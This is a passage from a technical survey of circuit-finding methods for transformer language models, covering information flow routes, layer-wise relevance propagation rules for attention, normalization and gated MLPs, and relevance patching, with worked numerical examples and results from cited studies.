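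### The IOI heads in GPT-2 small

To compare IFR with patching, Ferrando and Voita extracted routes for many IOI prompts with τ = 0.03 and counted how often each head had at least one edge in the route. Wang and colleagues had found most of the heads in these routes by patching, but several heads outside the known circuit also appeared on nearly every prompt.

Ferrando and Voita then repeated the count on sentences with three different names and subtracted the frequencies. This removed the generic heads and left a set closer to the manually identified circuit. They consider it an advantage that IFR can show both what a prediction uses in general and what is specific to the task. But the subtraction requires counterfactual prompts, which IFR was meant to avoid. On the greater-than task, the known heads also ranked among the most important, but the result of the subtraction depended on which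 start year the contrasting prompts used.

The previous-token heads, which copy information about each token to the next position, were about equally active in both sets of IOI prompts. Ferrando and Voita conclude that these heads are not specific to IOI. This holds for when the heads are active, but the frequencies don't measure what they write. In the IOI circuit, induction heads use the previous-token heads' output to detect that "John" has appeared before. In a sentence with three names, the previous-token heads still write their information, but it produces no match. Patching detects this difference because it replaces the content of a head's output, whereas a count of active edges can miss it.

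The comparison is encouraging but loose, because in the April 2024 version of the paper Ferrando and Voita show the overlap only as a plot. They don't count the heads recovered or give a faithfulness score for the routes. They do report finding similar routes in OPT-125m, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, and that their method runs about 100 times faster than ACDC.

Another advantage over patching, according to *Information Flow Routes*, is that IFR doesn't intervene on the model and so can't trigger the kind of self-repair that the backup name movers perform. For the same reason, IFR can't reveal a backup that contributes little to the ordinary run.

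### Ordinary text in Llama 2

Because IFR needs no matched prompts, Ferrando and Voita could run its scoring step on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 1,000 sentences from C4, a large collection of web text. They recorded the importance of every head and MLP at every token, without restricting the analysis to one task.

Some of the most important heads had simple functions. Ferrando and Voita define a previous-token head as one that, in at least 70 percent of cases, gets more than half of its influence from the previous token. They use each token's contribution instead of its attention weight because a head can attend strongly to a token that contributes very little. Almost all of these heads were by far the most important in their layers.

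Subword-merging heads carry information from the earlier pieces of a multi-token word to the later ones. A head counted as subword-merging if more than half of its influence came from earlier pieces of the same word in at least 70 percent of cases, it had almost no influence on first pieces, and it was not a previous-token head. The heads that met this definition were in the lower layers and were among the most important heads there.

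When Ferrando and Voita plotted the full set of importance scores for each token, function words such as prepositions formed separate clusters by part of speech, while nouns and verbs mostly overlapped. The first pieces of words were clearly separate from later pieces. The patterns followed the current token more closely than the next token.

One cluster had 826 points, 823 of which were the first period in a text. At these tokens, all heads and MLPs except those in the first and last few layers had near-zero importance. Later tokens attended to the period much as they did to the beginning-of-text token. This happened even when the period didn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas". Because IFR measures each update relative to the state it enters, the components could be writing very little at that position or writing ordinary amounts into a very large vector.

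The last experiments compared web text from C4 with computer code, addition and subtraction problems, and text in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish. Heads that mattered little on C4 became important in particular domains. For example, the top heads for addition were among the least important on C4, and they were different from the top heads for code or non-English text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, but a few were active for only one of them. Ferrando and Voita found heads for non-English text in general but none specific to a single language.

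Ferrando and Voita checked some of these heads using only the model's weights. For each head, they multiplied the value and output matrices together, broke the product into its main directions, and looked up which vocabulary tokens each direction promotes. One code head promoted forms of "return", and another promoted words such as "iOS", "Java" and "Android". The non-English heads promoted word fragments from several languages. This is better evidence than the activity scores alone, because it doesn't depend on IFR's distance measure or threshold. It helps show where the heads are active and what they write, but Ferrando and Voita did not test whether Llama 2 needs them by ablating them and measuring performance on code or arithmetic.

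### Later uses

Ferrando and Voita's code is publicly available in the LLM Transparency Tool, an interpretability program from Meta's AI research group. Later studies have used IFR mainly where patching would be slow or hard to set up.

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how the components behind factual recall change during training. They ran IFR on 40 of OLMo-7B's public training checkpoints and on the finished model. Their prompts covered ten kinds of fact, such as capitals and film directors. They counted a head as active if it appeared often enough in the circuits for any of four groups of tokens, which ranged from all the tokens in a sentence down to the answer to a single fact. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024 over training, and heads with a general role appeared before most of the specialized ones.

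Hakimi and colleagues counted a head as having a role only if it appeared in more than 10 percent of the relevant circuits on average, but they raised this threshold to 90 percent for MLPs. The threshold is separate from τ, but one would expect such a wide gap if IFR includes MLPs almost by default.

They also report that the heads specific to single facts kept changing. The sets of these heads in the finished model and in the snapshot before it had an overlap of only 0.2, where 1 means identical sets. But that snapshot is from step 200,000 and training ended after step 651,000, so the low overlap doesn't show that these heads were still changing near the end.

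In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used IFR alongside path patching to test whether a multilingual model uses the same circuit in two languages. They gave BLOOM-560M 50 IOI prompts in English and 50 in Chinese and compared how often each head appeared in the routes, again with τ = 0.03. The correlation between the two languages was 0.72. As a control, they compared English IOI with an unrelated English task, putting verbs in the past tense, which gave a correlation of 0.48.

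The control is needed because IFR includes generic heads, which raise the overlap between any two tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the heads shared with the control task were also active in Chinese IOI, and they say IFR tends to find larger circuits with more generic components than path patching does. They therefore used path patching to identify the circuit's heads and tested each head's function with the measures from the original IOI study. The model used mostly the same heads for the same functions in both languages, which agrees with the IFR result and is stronger evidence than the correlation.

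Path patching relies on a pair of prompts with different correct answers, which the past tense provides in English but not in Chinese. In English, "Yesterday I also" calls for "walked" and "Now I also" calls for "walk", but Chinese verbs have no such ending, so the right word is the same in both sentences. IFR doesn't need this contrast, so Zhang and colleagues could use it to compare the languages in a small model, Qwen2-0.5B. A head that copies the verb was active in both languages, while a head that promotes past-tense forms was often active only in English. The comparison is not quite even, since the model's top prediction was the right verb for 58 percent of the English prompts but only 26 percent of the Chinese ones.

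## Relevance propagation rules for attention and layer normalization

IFR finds what makes up a residual state regardless of what the model predicts from it, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the prediction. LRP takes one number, usually a logit or the difference between two logits, and distributes it backward through the layers, giving each neuron and input token a share. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to show which pixels an image classifier had relied on. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early adaptation to transformers, aimed to score attention heads instead of words, so it stopped the backward pass at the layer under study.

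### Sharing out a logit

Take a network with inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, two ReLU neurons and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = ReLU(2 + 1) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) = ReLU(4 − 3) = 1

logit = h₁ + 2h₂ = 3 + 2 = 5

The logit starts with a relevance equal to its value, 5. The neurons supplied 3 and 2 of that, so those are their relevances. The first neuron's 3 goes back to the inputs as 2 and 1. The second neuron has a relevance of 2, and its inputs contributed 4 and −3 to a sum of 1, so they get 2 · 4/1 = 8 and 2 · (−3)/1 = −6. In total x₁ gets 10 and x₂ gets −5, which add up to the logit. This is the 0-rule:

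Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ · wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to neuron j, and zⱼ is the sum that neuron j receives.

The rule works poorly for the second neuron, whose inputs nearly cancel, because it gives them large shares of opposite sign. The ε-rule adds a small number with the same sign as zⱼ to the denominator. The γ-rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before calculating the shares. The table shows how each rule divides the second neuron's relevance of 2.

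| Rule | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 3.2 | −1.2 | 2 |

The ε-rule loses some relevance, though practical values of ε are closer to a millionth than to 1. The γ-rule keeps the total but shrinks the negative share toward zero as γ grows. According to Arras and colleagues, the ε-rule works well on language, while image models do better with rules that favour positive contributions. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) set γ to 130 for the convolutional layer of an image transformer but only 0.001 for its linear layers, which makes the rule there almost the same as the 0-rule. A large γ would be a poor choice for finding circuits because it hides components that suppress an answer, such as the negative name movers.

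### Running LRP as a gradient

Near the chosen input, the logit in the example is 5x₁ − 5x₂, so its gradient is (5, −5). Multiplying the gradient by the inputs gives 10 and −5, the same as the 0-rule. To see why, write each neuron's relevance as its value times a coefficient, Rⱼ = zⱼ · cⱼ. The zⱼ in the 0-rule then cancels:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · cⱼ

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, uses the sum on the right to pass a gradient through a linear layer. LRP can therefore run as an ordinary backward pass with different derivatives at the nonlinear steps, followed by one multiplication by the activations.

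*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) implements this by marking certain factors as constants, which leaves the model's output unchanged but stops the gradient from passing through them. Arras and colleagues later proved that this method reproduces all the usual LRP rules for transformers. It also removes the need for ε, because no division remains. When a neuron's inputs nearly cancel, its value and therefore its relevance are small, so its inputs' shares stay moderate.

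### Normalization and Euler's theorem

A transformer has normalization layers, and there the unmodified gradient fails. Normalization ignores the scale of its input. If f is any quantity computed from the normalized vector, multiplying every entry of the input x by a positive number α changes nothing:

f(αx) = f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0

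The left side is the sum of the gradient × input scores, so those scores always sum to zero. This is a case of Euler's theorem, which says that the sum equals k · f if scaling the input by α scales f by αᵏ. The exponent k is 0 for normalization and 1 for linear layers and ReLUs without biases, which is why the small network's scores added up to the logit.

Real normalization layers add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation isn't quite complete. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction of relevance that survives is

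constant / (variance + constant)

With a variance of 1 and a constant of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 gets through.

The invented model from the first section has a final residual stream of (7, 1), a divisor of 5 and a logit difference of 1.2. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to the residual stream is (0.032, −0.224), which gives the second column below.

| Source | Gradient × input | Divisor frozen | Effect of deleting the source |
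|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.19 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Head A | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| Head B | −0.26 | −0.4 | −0.21 |
| MLP | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.2 | 0.55 |

Ali and colleagues fix this with the LN-rule, which treats the divisor as a constant. The normalization then only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a constant. Both operations are linear, so the 0-rule applies. The scores again add up to 1.2 and match direct logit attribution.

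However, the LN-rule doesn't estimate the effect of deletion. The plain gradient is closer to that effect for all four sources, although it wrongly ranks the MLP above head A. The difference is clearest for the embedding, which adds equally to both logits and so contributes nothing to their difference. But it also enlarges the divisor, so deleting it would raise the logit difference by 0.21. The argument for freezing the divisor is that relevance scores should be shares of the output, and the unmodified scores sum to zero.

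GPT-2 applies its last normalization to the residual stream itself, and the others to copies that feed the attention layers and MLPs. The relevance that the plain gradient passes back from an MLP to the residual stream therefore sums to almost zero, however much the MLP received. The problem is worse in BERT, which normalizes the stream after every addition, so the total collapses each time.

### Two ways through attention

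Plain gradient attribution assigns a head's whole output to its values, then assigns additional relevance to the queries and keys for their effect on the attention weights. Ali and colleagues show that this excess is twice the covariance between the attention scores and the values. The factor of two arises because each score is the product of a query and a key, and both receive the full covariance.

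The small head from the CD-T section has scores of 3 and 1, values of 2.5 and 1, and an output of 2.321. If the output's relevance is also 2.321, the methods divide it as follows.

| Method | Values | Keys | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.202 and 0.119 | 0.472 and −0.157 | 0.315 | 2.951 |
| Weights frozen | 2.202 and 0.119 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2.321 |
| AttnLRP | 1.101 and 0.060 | 0.118 and −0.039 | 0.079 | 1.318 |

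Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants. This conserves relevance, but the queries and keys receive none. The rule therefore misses the S-inhibition heads, as IFR does.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, designed for transformers, opens that route in three steps:

1. Give half of the output's relevance to the values and half to the attention weights.
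2. Carry the weights' half back through the softmax by ordinary gradient × input:

   R(scoreᵢ) = scoreᵢ · (R(weightᵢ) − weightᵢ · Σⱼ R(weightⱼ))

3. Give half of each score's relevance to the query and half to the key.

Most of the relevance that enters the softmax is lost there. In the example, the weights receive 1.161, but only 0.157 reaches the scores. Arras and colleagues defend this loss by comparing it to the relevance assigned to a bias. They attribute the lost share to the softmax's default of equal weights rather than to any of the inputs.

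The argument is sound in principle, but the softmax rule doesn't remove exactly the default's share. That share is 0.875, half of the 1.75 that equal weights would output, while the rule removes 1.003. The amounts differ because the rule uses a linear approximation of a curve.

The slope is a worse guide when a head attends almost entirely to one token. If the scores were 10 and 0, the head would put over 99.99 percent of its attention on the first position. The softmax is nearly flat there, so the query and keys would together receive a relevance of less than 0.001, even though setting the query to zero would lower the output from 2.5 to 1.75. AttnLRP can credit a head for redirecting attention, but it gives very little credit when the redirection is almost complete.

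The first step also biases circuits toward direct contributions, because relevance is halved each time it travels back through a head's values, while relevance that stays in the residual stream keeps its full size. A contribution that passes through the values of three heads gets an eighth of the relevance it would have if the attention weights were frozen. CD-T has a similar bias, for a different reason.

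### Activations, gates and positions

For activation functions, LRP uses the identity rule, which passes a neuron's relevance from its output to its input unchanged. The gradient version replaces the activation function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input, treated as a constant. Arras and colleagues note that early versions of LRP for transformers, including the one by Ali and colleagues, applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks, not to the activation functions in the MLPs.

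A gated MLP also multiplies two vectors entry by entry. AttnLRP applies the half rule here, as it does in attention. To implement it for a product a · b, Arras and colleagues compute

½ · a · b + [½ · a · b]

and freeze the part in brackets. The value is still a · b, but the gradient is half as large.

Relevance propagation also needs rules for token positions. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, while Llama encodes position by rotating the queries and keys. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that LRP should treat position as an input with its own relevance. For learned positions, they split the relevance of the first residual state between the token and position vectors using the usual rule for sums. In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, position received 9 to 22 percent of the total relevance.

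This affects conservation only if the position's share of the relevance is discarded. Ali and colleagues measured relevance at the sum of the token and position vectors, so their totals already included that share. But it still matters for interpretation because a previous-token head, for instance, chooses where to attend by position rather than token identity.

Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation in rotary position embeddings as a factor in a product and give it half the relevance of the rotated query or key. They do this in every layer, then add up only the positive scores for each token. Because this leaves out the negative scores, the final token scores no longer sum to the logit, even though the propagation rules conserve relevance.

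Bakish and colleagues tested their method by masking tokens in order of relevance and tracking the model's output. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained to classify movie reviews, the area under the resulting curve was 0.779 with AttnLRP and 0.796 with their method in one version of the test, and 0.777 and 0.790 in the other. Positional relevance alone gave 0.771 in both versions, which they take as evidence that much of the signal comes from position.

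That conclusion is too strong for a model with rotations. Under their rule, a token's positional score in each layer is half the relevance of its rotated query plus half that of its rotated key. The result may show that query and key relevance is useful, whatever its source. The way the scores are combined also matters, because the areas fell to 0.759 and 0.758, below AttnLRP's, when Bakish and colleagues removed the per-layer accounting of positive scores.

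### Rules for individual operations

Software for LRP usually attaches rules to whole modules, such as an attention layer, so each new architecture needs new code. Lee and Millan Arias instead attach rules to the basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, that a deep learning library records when it runs a model. Their system, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92 percent of the 31,465 recorded steps in 15 models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2, the speech model Whisper and Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

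The main technical difficulty is that the library saves only the values needed to compute gradients. Dividing relevance between the terms of a + b requires both a and b, but the gradient of a sum doesn't depend on either, so the library doesn't save them. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder called a promise and continues backward until it finds a saved value from which it can recompute the missing one. It then fills in the postponed relevance.

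The rule that covers an operation may not be a good one. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to absolute size, but the result then depends on the order in which terms are added. Suppose the terms are 3, −2 and 1, and their sum has a relevance of 2. If the model first adds 3 and −2, the 3 gets 0.6. If it first adds −2 and 1, the 3 gets 1.5. The signed 0-rule gives it 3 in either order. Since a residual stream is a long chain of additions, a circuit search would be safer with the signed version.

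On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP in a test that removes image patches in order of relevance. Both scored 1.46, while random order scored about zero. Lee and Millan Arias had tuned DynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP in this experiment, so the match mostly confirms that the software works. They also skipped the softmax in this setup.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on Llama 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and image transformers. Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit with LRP and found more mixed results. Lapuschkin and Samek worked on both studies.

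The corrected subject-verb dataset has about 29,000 natural sentences, each with at least one misleading noun between the subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". As before, a method scores 1 if it always ranks the subject first.

| Model | LRP, weights frozen | AttnLRP | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| BERT-large | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
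| GPT-2 small | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Changing the backward pass clearly helps. On GPT-2 small, unmodified gradient × input did no better than random scores, while both versions of LRP did far better on every model. The best rule for attention is less clear, since freezing the attention weights works better on GPT-2 but worse on BERT and Llama, at both sizes. Gated MLPs can't fully explain the difference, because BERT has ordinary MLPs like GPT-2's but gives results like Llama's. This is a problem for circuit work because most known circuits are in GPT-2 small, and a rule that does well there may be wrong for a newer model.

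The signs of the relevance scores were less informative than their ranks. Arras and colleagues also tested whether the subject had positive relevance and the other tokens had zero or negative relevance, and both versions of LRP did worse than chance on all six models. They attribute this to the metric, which is reasonable, since a word can support the right verb without being its subject. But the result is still a reason not to treat every token with positive relevance as part of the mechanism.

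### Relevance and deletion

A subject-verb test assumes that the model relies on the word that grammar says it should. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, instead compared LRP with what happens when each token is removed:

leave-one-out score of i = f(x) − f(x without i)

You and colleagues make two criticisms of AttnLRP. The first is that its half rule for products gives scores that depend on how the function is written, as with the nested products discussed earlier. To test this on a trained model, they built an attention layer without a softmax and trained it to recognize handwritten digits. Without the softmax, the layer can compute (Q · Kᵀ) · V or Q · (Kᵀ · V), where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. Both give the same output, but AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlations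 with the leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07.

This proves that the rule lacks implementation invariance, but the result has limited practical importance. You and colleagues acknowledge that the two products can't be regrouped in an ordinary transformer, because the softmax sits between them. Integrated gradients gave the same scores for both versions, as its implementation invariance requires, but those scores were poor, with a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out.

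A more realistic example is the relevance rule for positional rotations. The query keeps all of its relevance if the rule treats the rotation as a constant and half if the rule treats it as a factor, although the model computes the same thing in both cases.

The second criticism, from You et al., is about the softmax rule. They argue that it can credit inputs for a uniform default that doesn't depend on them, and that a slope doesn't capture the large changes caused by removing a token. They compared AttnLRP with the frozen-weight version, which they call CP-LRP, on BERT classifiers for two sets of movie reviews. The table shows each method's correlation with leave-one-out scores and its deletion gap, which is larger if the output falls quickly when the most relevant tokens are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first.

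| Ranking by | Correlation, short reviews | Gap, short reviews | Correlation, long reviews | Gap, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

Bypassing the softmax more than doubled the correlation on short reviews but made almost no difference on long ones, and a different method had the best deletion gap on each dataset. This is good evidence that the softmax rule can reduce agreement with deletion, but not that it usually does.

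The last row raises a doubt about using leave-one-out scores as the standard. Ranking tokens by these scores produced a smaller gap than either version of LRP, and on long reviews the gap was less than half as large. Part of the reason may be that the gap test removed 16 tokens at a time from long reviews, while leave-one-out removed only one. Another reason is probably redundancy. If a review calls a film "dull" and "boring", deleting either word changes little, so both get low leave-one-out scores, although the model relies on them together. The backup name movers cause the same problem when researchers patch one head at a time.

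You et al. also bypassed the softmax in only some layers. On short reviews, bypassing it in the last six of BERT's 12 layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than bypassing it in every layer did. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers. Results on long reviews support this for the middle layers but not for the last two, where bypassing the softmax lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

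Arras et al.'s defence of the softmax rule predates this study and addresses only part of its findings. A bias-like default explains why the scores don't add up to the logit, but not why they agree less well with deletion. You et al. suggest that a single rule for a larger part of the attention block might avoid both problems, though they leave its design to future work.

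## Using relevance scores to select nodes and edges

A backward relevance pass goes through every component on its way to the input tokens, so it can score components as well as tokens. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* used LRP this way in 2019 to score attention heads in translation models. The encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, had six layers of eight heads. To score a head, the researchers started from the logit of the model's top choice for the next token and added up the relevance of all the neurons in the head's output. They then divided this sum by the total for the head's layer and averaged the result over many sentences.

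In each layer, a few heads had far more relevance than the rest, and many of these had a recognizable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. In the first layer, the most relevant head attended to the rarest words in the sentence. For one model, the researchers also ranked heads by how sharply they focus on one token. This simpler ranking mostly agreed with the relevance ranking, but it did not pick out the rare-word head.

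To check the LRP ranking, the researchers gave every head a trainable gate and penalized the model for keeping gates open. Closing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points, and the heads with recognizable functions stayed open longest. This supports the ranking only loosely, because the encoder kept training while the gates closed and some of the remaining heads took on new functions. A circuit search also needs to compare scores across layers, which isn't possible here because each score is divided by its layer's total.

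### From coefficients to a circuit

LRP can run as a modified gradient calculation, which gives every activation a coefficient in place of its gradient. The score of a node is then a dot product:

score(node) = activation · coefficient

An edge needs the coefficient at the point where the receiver reads the residual stream:

score(sender → receiver) = sender's activation · coefficient at the receiver's input

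Suppose a head outputs (3, 1), which feeds only into a later MLP and the final logits. If the coefficient is (0.5, 0.1) at the MLP's input and (0.2, −0.2) on the direct route to the logits, the two edges score 1.6 and 0.4. The head's coefficient is the sum of these two coefficients, (0.7, −0.1), so the head scores 2.0. A node's score is always the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges.

If there is a counterfactual prompt, the change in the sender's activation can replace the activation itself in both formulas. The edge formula then becomes edge attribution patching with a different coefficient.

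The researcher builds a circuit by keeping either a fixed number of the highest-scoring nodes or edges, or all those that score above a threshold. If the scores add up to the logit, the threshold can be a fraction of that logit. Ranking by absolute value keeps components that lower the answer's logit, while ranking by signed value drops them and can raise faithfulness above one.

### Relevance patching

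RelP changes one factor in the formula for attribution patching:

attribution patching: (original activation − counterfactual activation) · gradient

RelP: (original activation − counterfactual activation) · LRP coefficient

The invented model with a residual stream of (7, 1) and a divisor of 5 shows when this helps. Head A outputs (5, 0), and the logit difference is 1.2. Suppose swapping the names in the prompt makes head A output (0, 5) instead. The table compares patching in that output with setting the head's output to zero.

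| Replacement for head A's output | Actual effect | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5), from the swapped prompt | 2.09 | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| (0, 0) | 0.57 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The swapped output is as large as the original, so the divisor falls only from 5 to 4.47, and treating it as a constant introduces little error. Zeroing the head reduces the divisor to 1.58, and both estimates are then poor. RelP's accuracy therefore depends on the counterfactual as well as the rules.

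Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts built from three templates, with the two names swapped in each pair. Swapping the names is the favourable case in this example. They scored the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs in eight models, then correlated each method's scores with the effects found by activation patching. In the table, AtP stands for attribution patching.

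| Model | MLP: AtP | RelP | Attention: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
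| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP has a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is attention in GPT-2 small, where RelP scores 0.962 and attribution patching 0.979. The gain is largest for the MLPs of GPT-2 large, where RelP scores 0.956 and attribution patching only 0.006.

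Much of the gap in GPT-2 small probably comes from the first MLP. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching and co-wrote RelP, had found that this MLP acts as an extension of the embedding and that linear estimates of its effect are unreliable. The comparison uses Pearson correlation, which is sensitive to a single bad estimate of a large effect. It also ignores scale, so a method that estimated every effect at twice its true size would still score 1.

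The results for Qwen2-7B are much weaker, at 0.549 to 0.622. It is the largest of the eight models, but one model isn't enough to tell whether size is the cause. Qwen2-0.5B has the same kind of gated MLP and does well, so gating alone can't explain the weaker results.

RelP's general description includes a rule that freezes attention weights, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't use it in these experiments. They froze the normalization divisors and the activation ratios, applied the half rule to the gated MLPs of Qwen2 and Gemma 2, and used the ordinary gradient through attention. A head can therefore receive relevance for influencing where another head attends, but the scores no longer add up to the logit difference. The smaller gains on attention outputs are unsurprising, since no special rule was applied to attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that choosing rules for attention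 more carefully could improve these scores.

### Circuits of features

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits whose nodes are much smaller than heads or MLPs. They took the nodes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, called a feature, is meant to have one readable meaning. An error term accounts for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

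The task was subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" instead of "has". Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored the features on 300 prompts and tested the resulting circuits on 100 others, using mean ablation. They excluded the first third of each circuit from the test because early components often respond to particular words, which might not appear in the test prompts.

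About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps, although RelP needed only one backward pass. RelP did better than integrated gradients when the nodes were neurons, or when the circuits excluded the error terms from attention and MLPs. Removing the error terms in the residual stream badly damaged performance, so the features alone don't explain the behaviour.

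### Circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that neurons make good units for circuits, contrary to common belief. They say earlier comparisons treated each coordinate of an MLP's output as a neuron. Actual neurons have a special status because the activation function acts on each one separately, but the MLP's second matrix then mixes them together, so the output coordinates lack that status. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, switching from output coordinates to actual neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

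Replacing integrated gradients with RelP made the circuits smaller still. Arora and colleagues had independently developed the same kind of score and adopted the name RelP, but their version freezes the attention weights. They tested it on four types of agreement sentence in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 prompt pairs per type to find the circuit and 40 to test it. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating those neurons and keeping the rest removed almost all of the model's preference for the right verb.

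Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and each is counted separately at every token position, so 200 is a tiny fraction of the total. But the test ablates only neurons and leaves the attention heads running, so these circuits don't show which heads carry the subject's number to the verb. Similarly, the greater-than circuits found by CD-T kept all their MLPs.

The high faithfulness also suggests that freezing attention does little harm on agreement, though it could do more on IOI.

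Arora and colleagues also tried RelP without counterfactual prompts, replacing the counterfactual activation with zero. The score then becomes activation times coefficient, which is ordinary LRP relevance. RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. This version doesn't need prompts that match token by token, but it still relies on a contrast, because the metric is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. The mean ablation used in the main test also needs a set of prompts to average over.

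To score an edge between two neurons, they multiply the source's share of the target's activation by the target's own score:

flow = (amount that the source contributes to the target / target's activation) · score of the target

If the source contributes 1 to a target whose activation is 5 and whose score is 1.5, the flow is (1/5) × 1.5 = 0.3. Dividing by the activation also corrects the sign. If the activation is −5 and the source contributes −1, the flow is again 0.3 because the contribution and the activation have the same sign.

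A circuit with roughly 100,000 of the up to 500,000 possible edges between the top 1,000 neurons reached more than 80 percent faithfulness. Blocking the backward pass at the MLPs in between gave the best results, so that each edge measured only the direct route. Without the block, an edge from A to C also includes A's effect through B, which the edges from A to B and from B to C already cover. Even with the block, the circuit has far too many edges for anyone to read.

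A case study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows how much manual work remains. The model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 percent of the total for the five highest logits, except for 12 that they excluded by hand, which left 257. They then used automatically generated descriptions to choose 23 neurons with meaningful roles and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

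They then tested the groups by multiplying their activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, and every group except "state" could change the top answer. They chose the constant separately for each group, which makes a change easier to find. In a broader test on all 50 questions of this kind, adjusting the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. These interventions are good evidence that the selected neurons affect the answer, but the descriptions and the choice of 23 neurons depend on human judgment.

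### When attention scores compensate for one another

Freezing attention ignores the contribution of queries and keys, and ordinary gradients can greatly underestimate it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) traces the underestimate to redundancy within a single attention head. If two tokens have similar values, reducing the attention score of one shifts its weight to the other, so the output barely changes.

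The gradient with respect to the score of position j shows the same thing:

gradientⱼ = weightⱼ · Σₖ weightₖ · (gⱼ − gₖ)

where gⱼ is the effect on the output of a small increase in the attention weight at position j. If all the positions with substantial weights have the same g, the differences between them are zero. The remaining terms contain tiny weights, so the gradient almost vanishes.

For example, an attention head with scores of 3, 3 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0 has weights of 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024 and an output of 0.976. Setting either of the first two scores to zero lowers the output by only 0.021, but setting both to zero lowers it by 0.309. The gradient of the output with respect to each of these two scores is 0.012, so multiplying each gradient by its score and adding the results gives an estimate of 0.071 for the joint effect.

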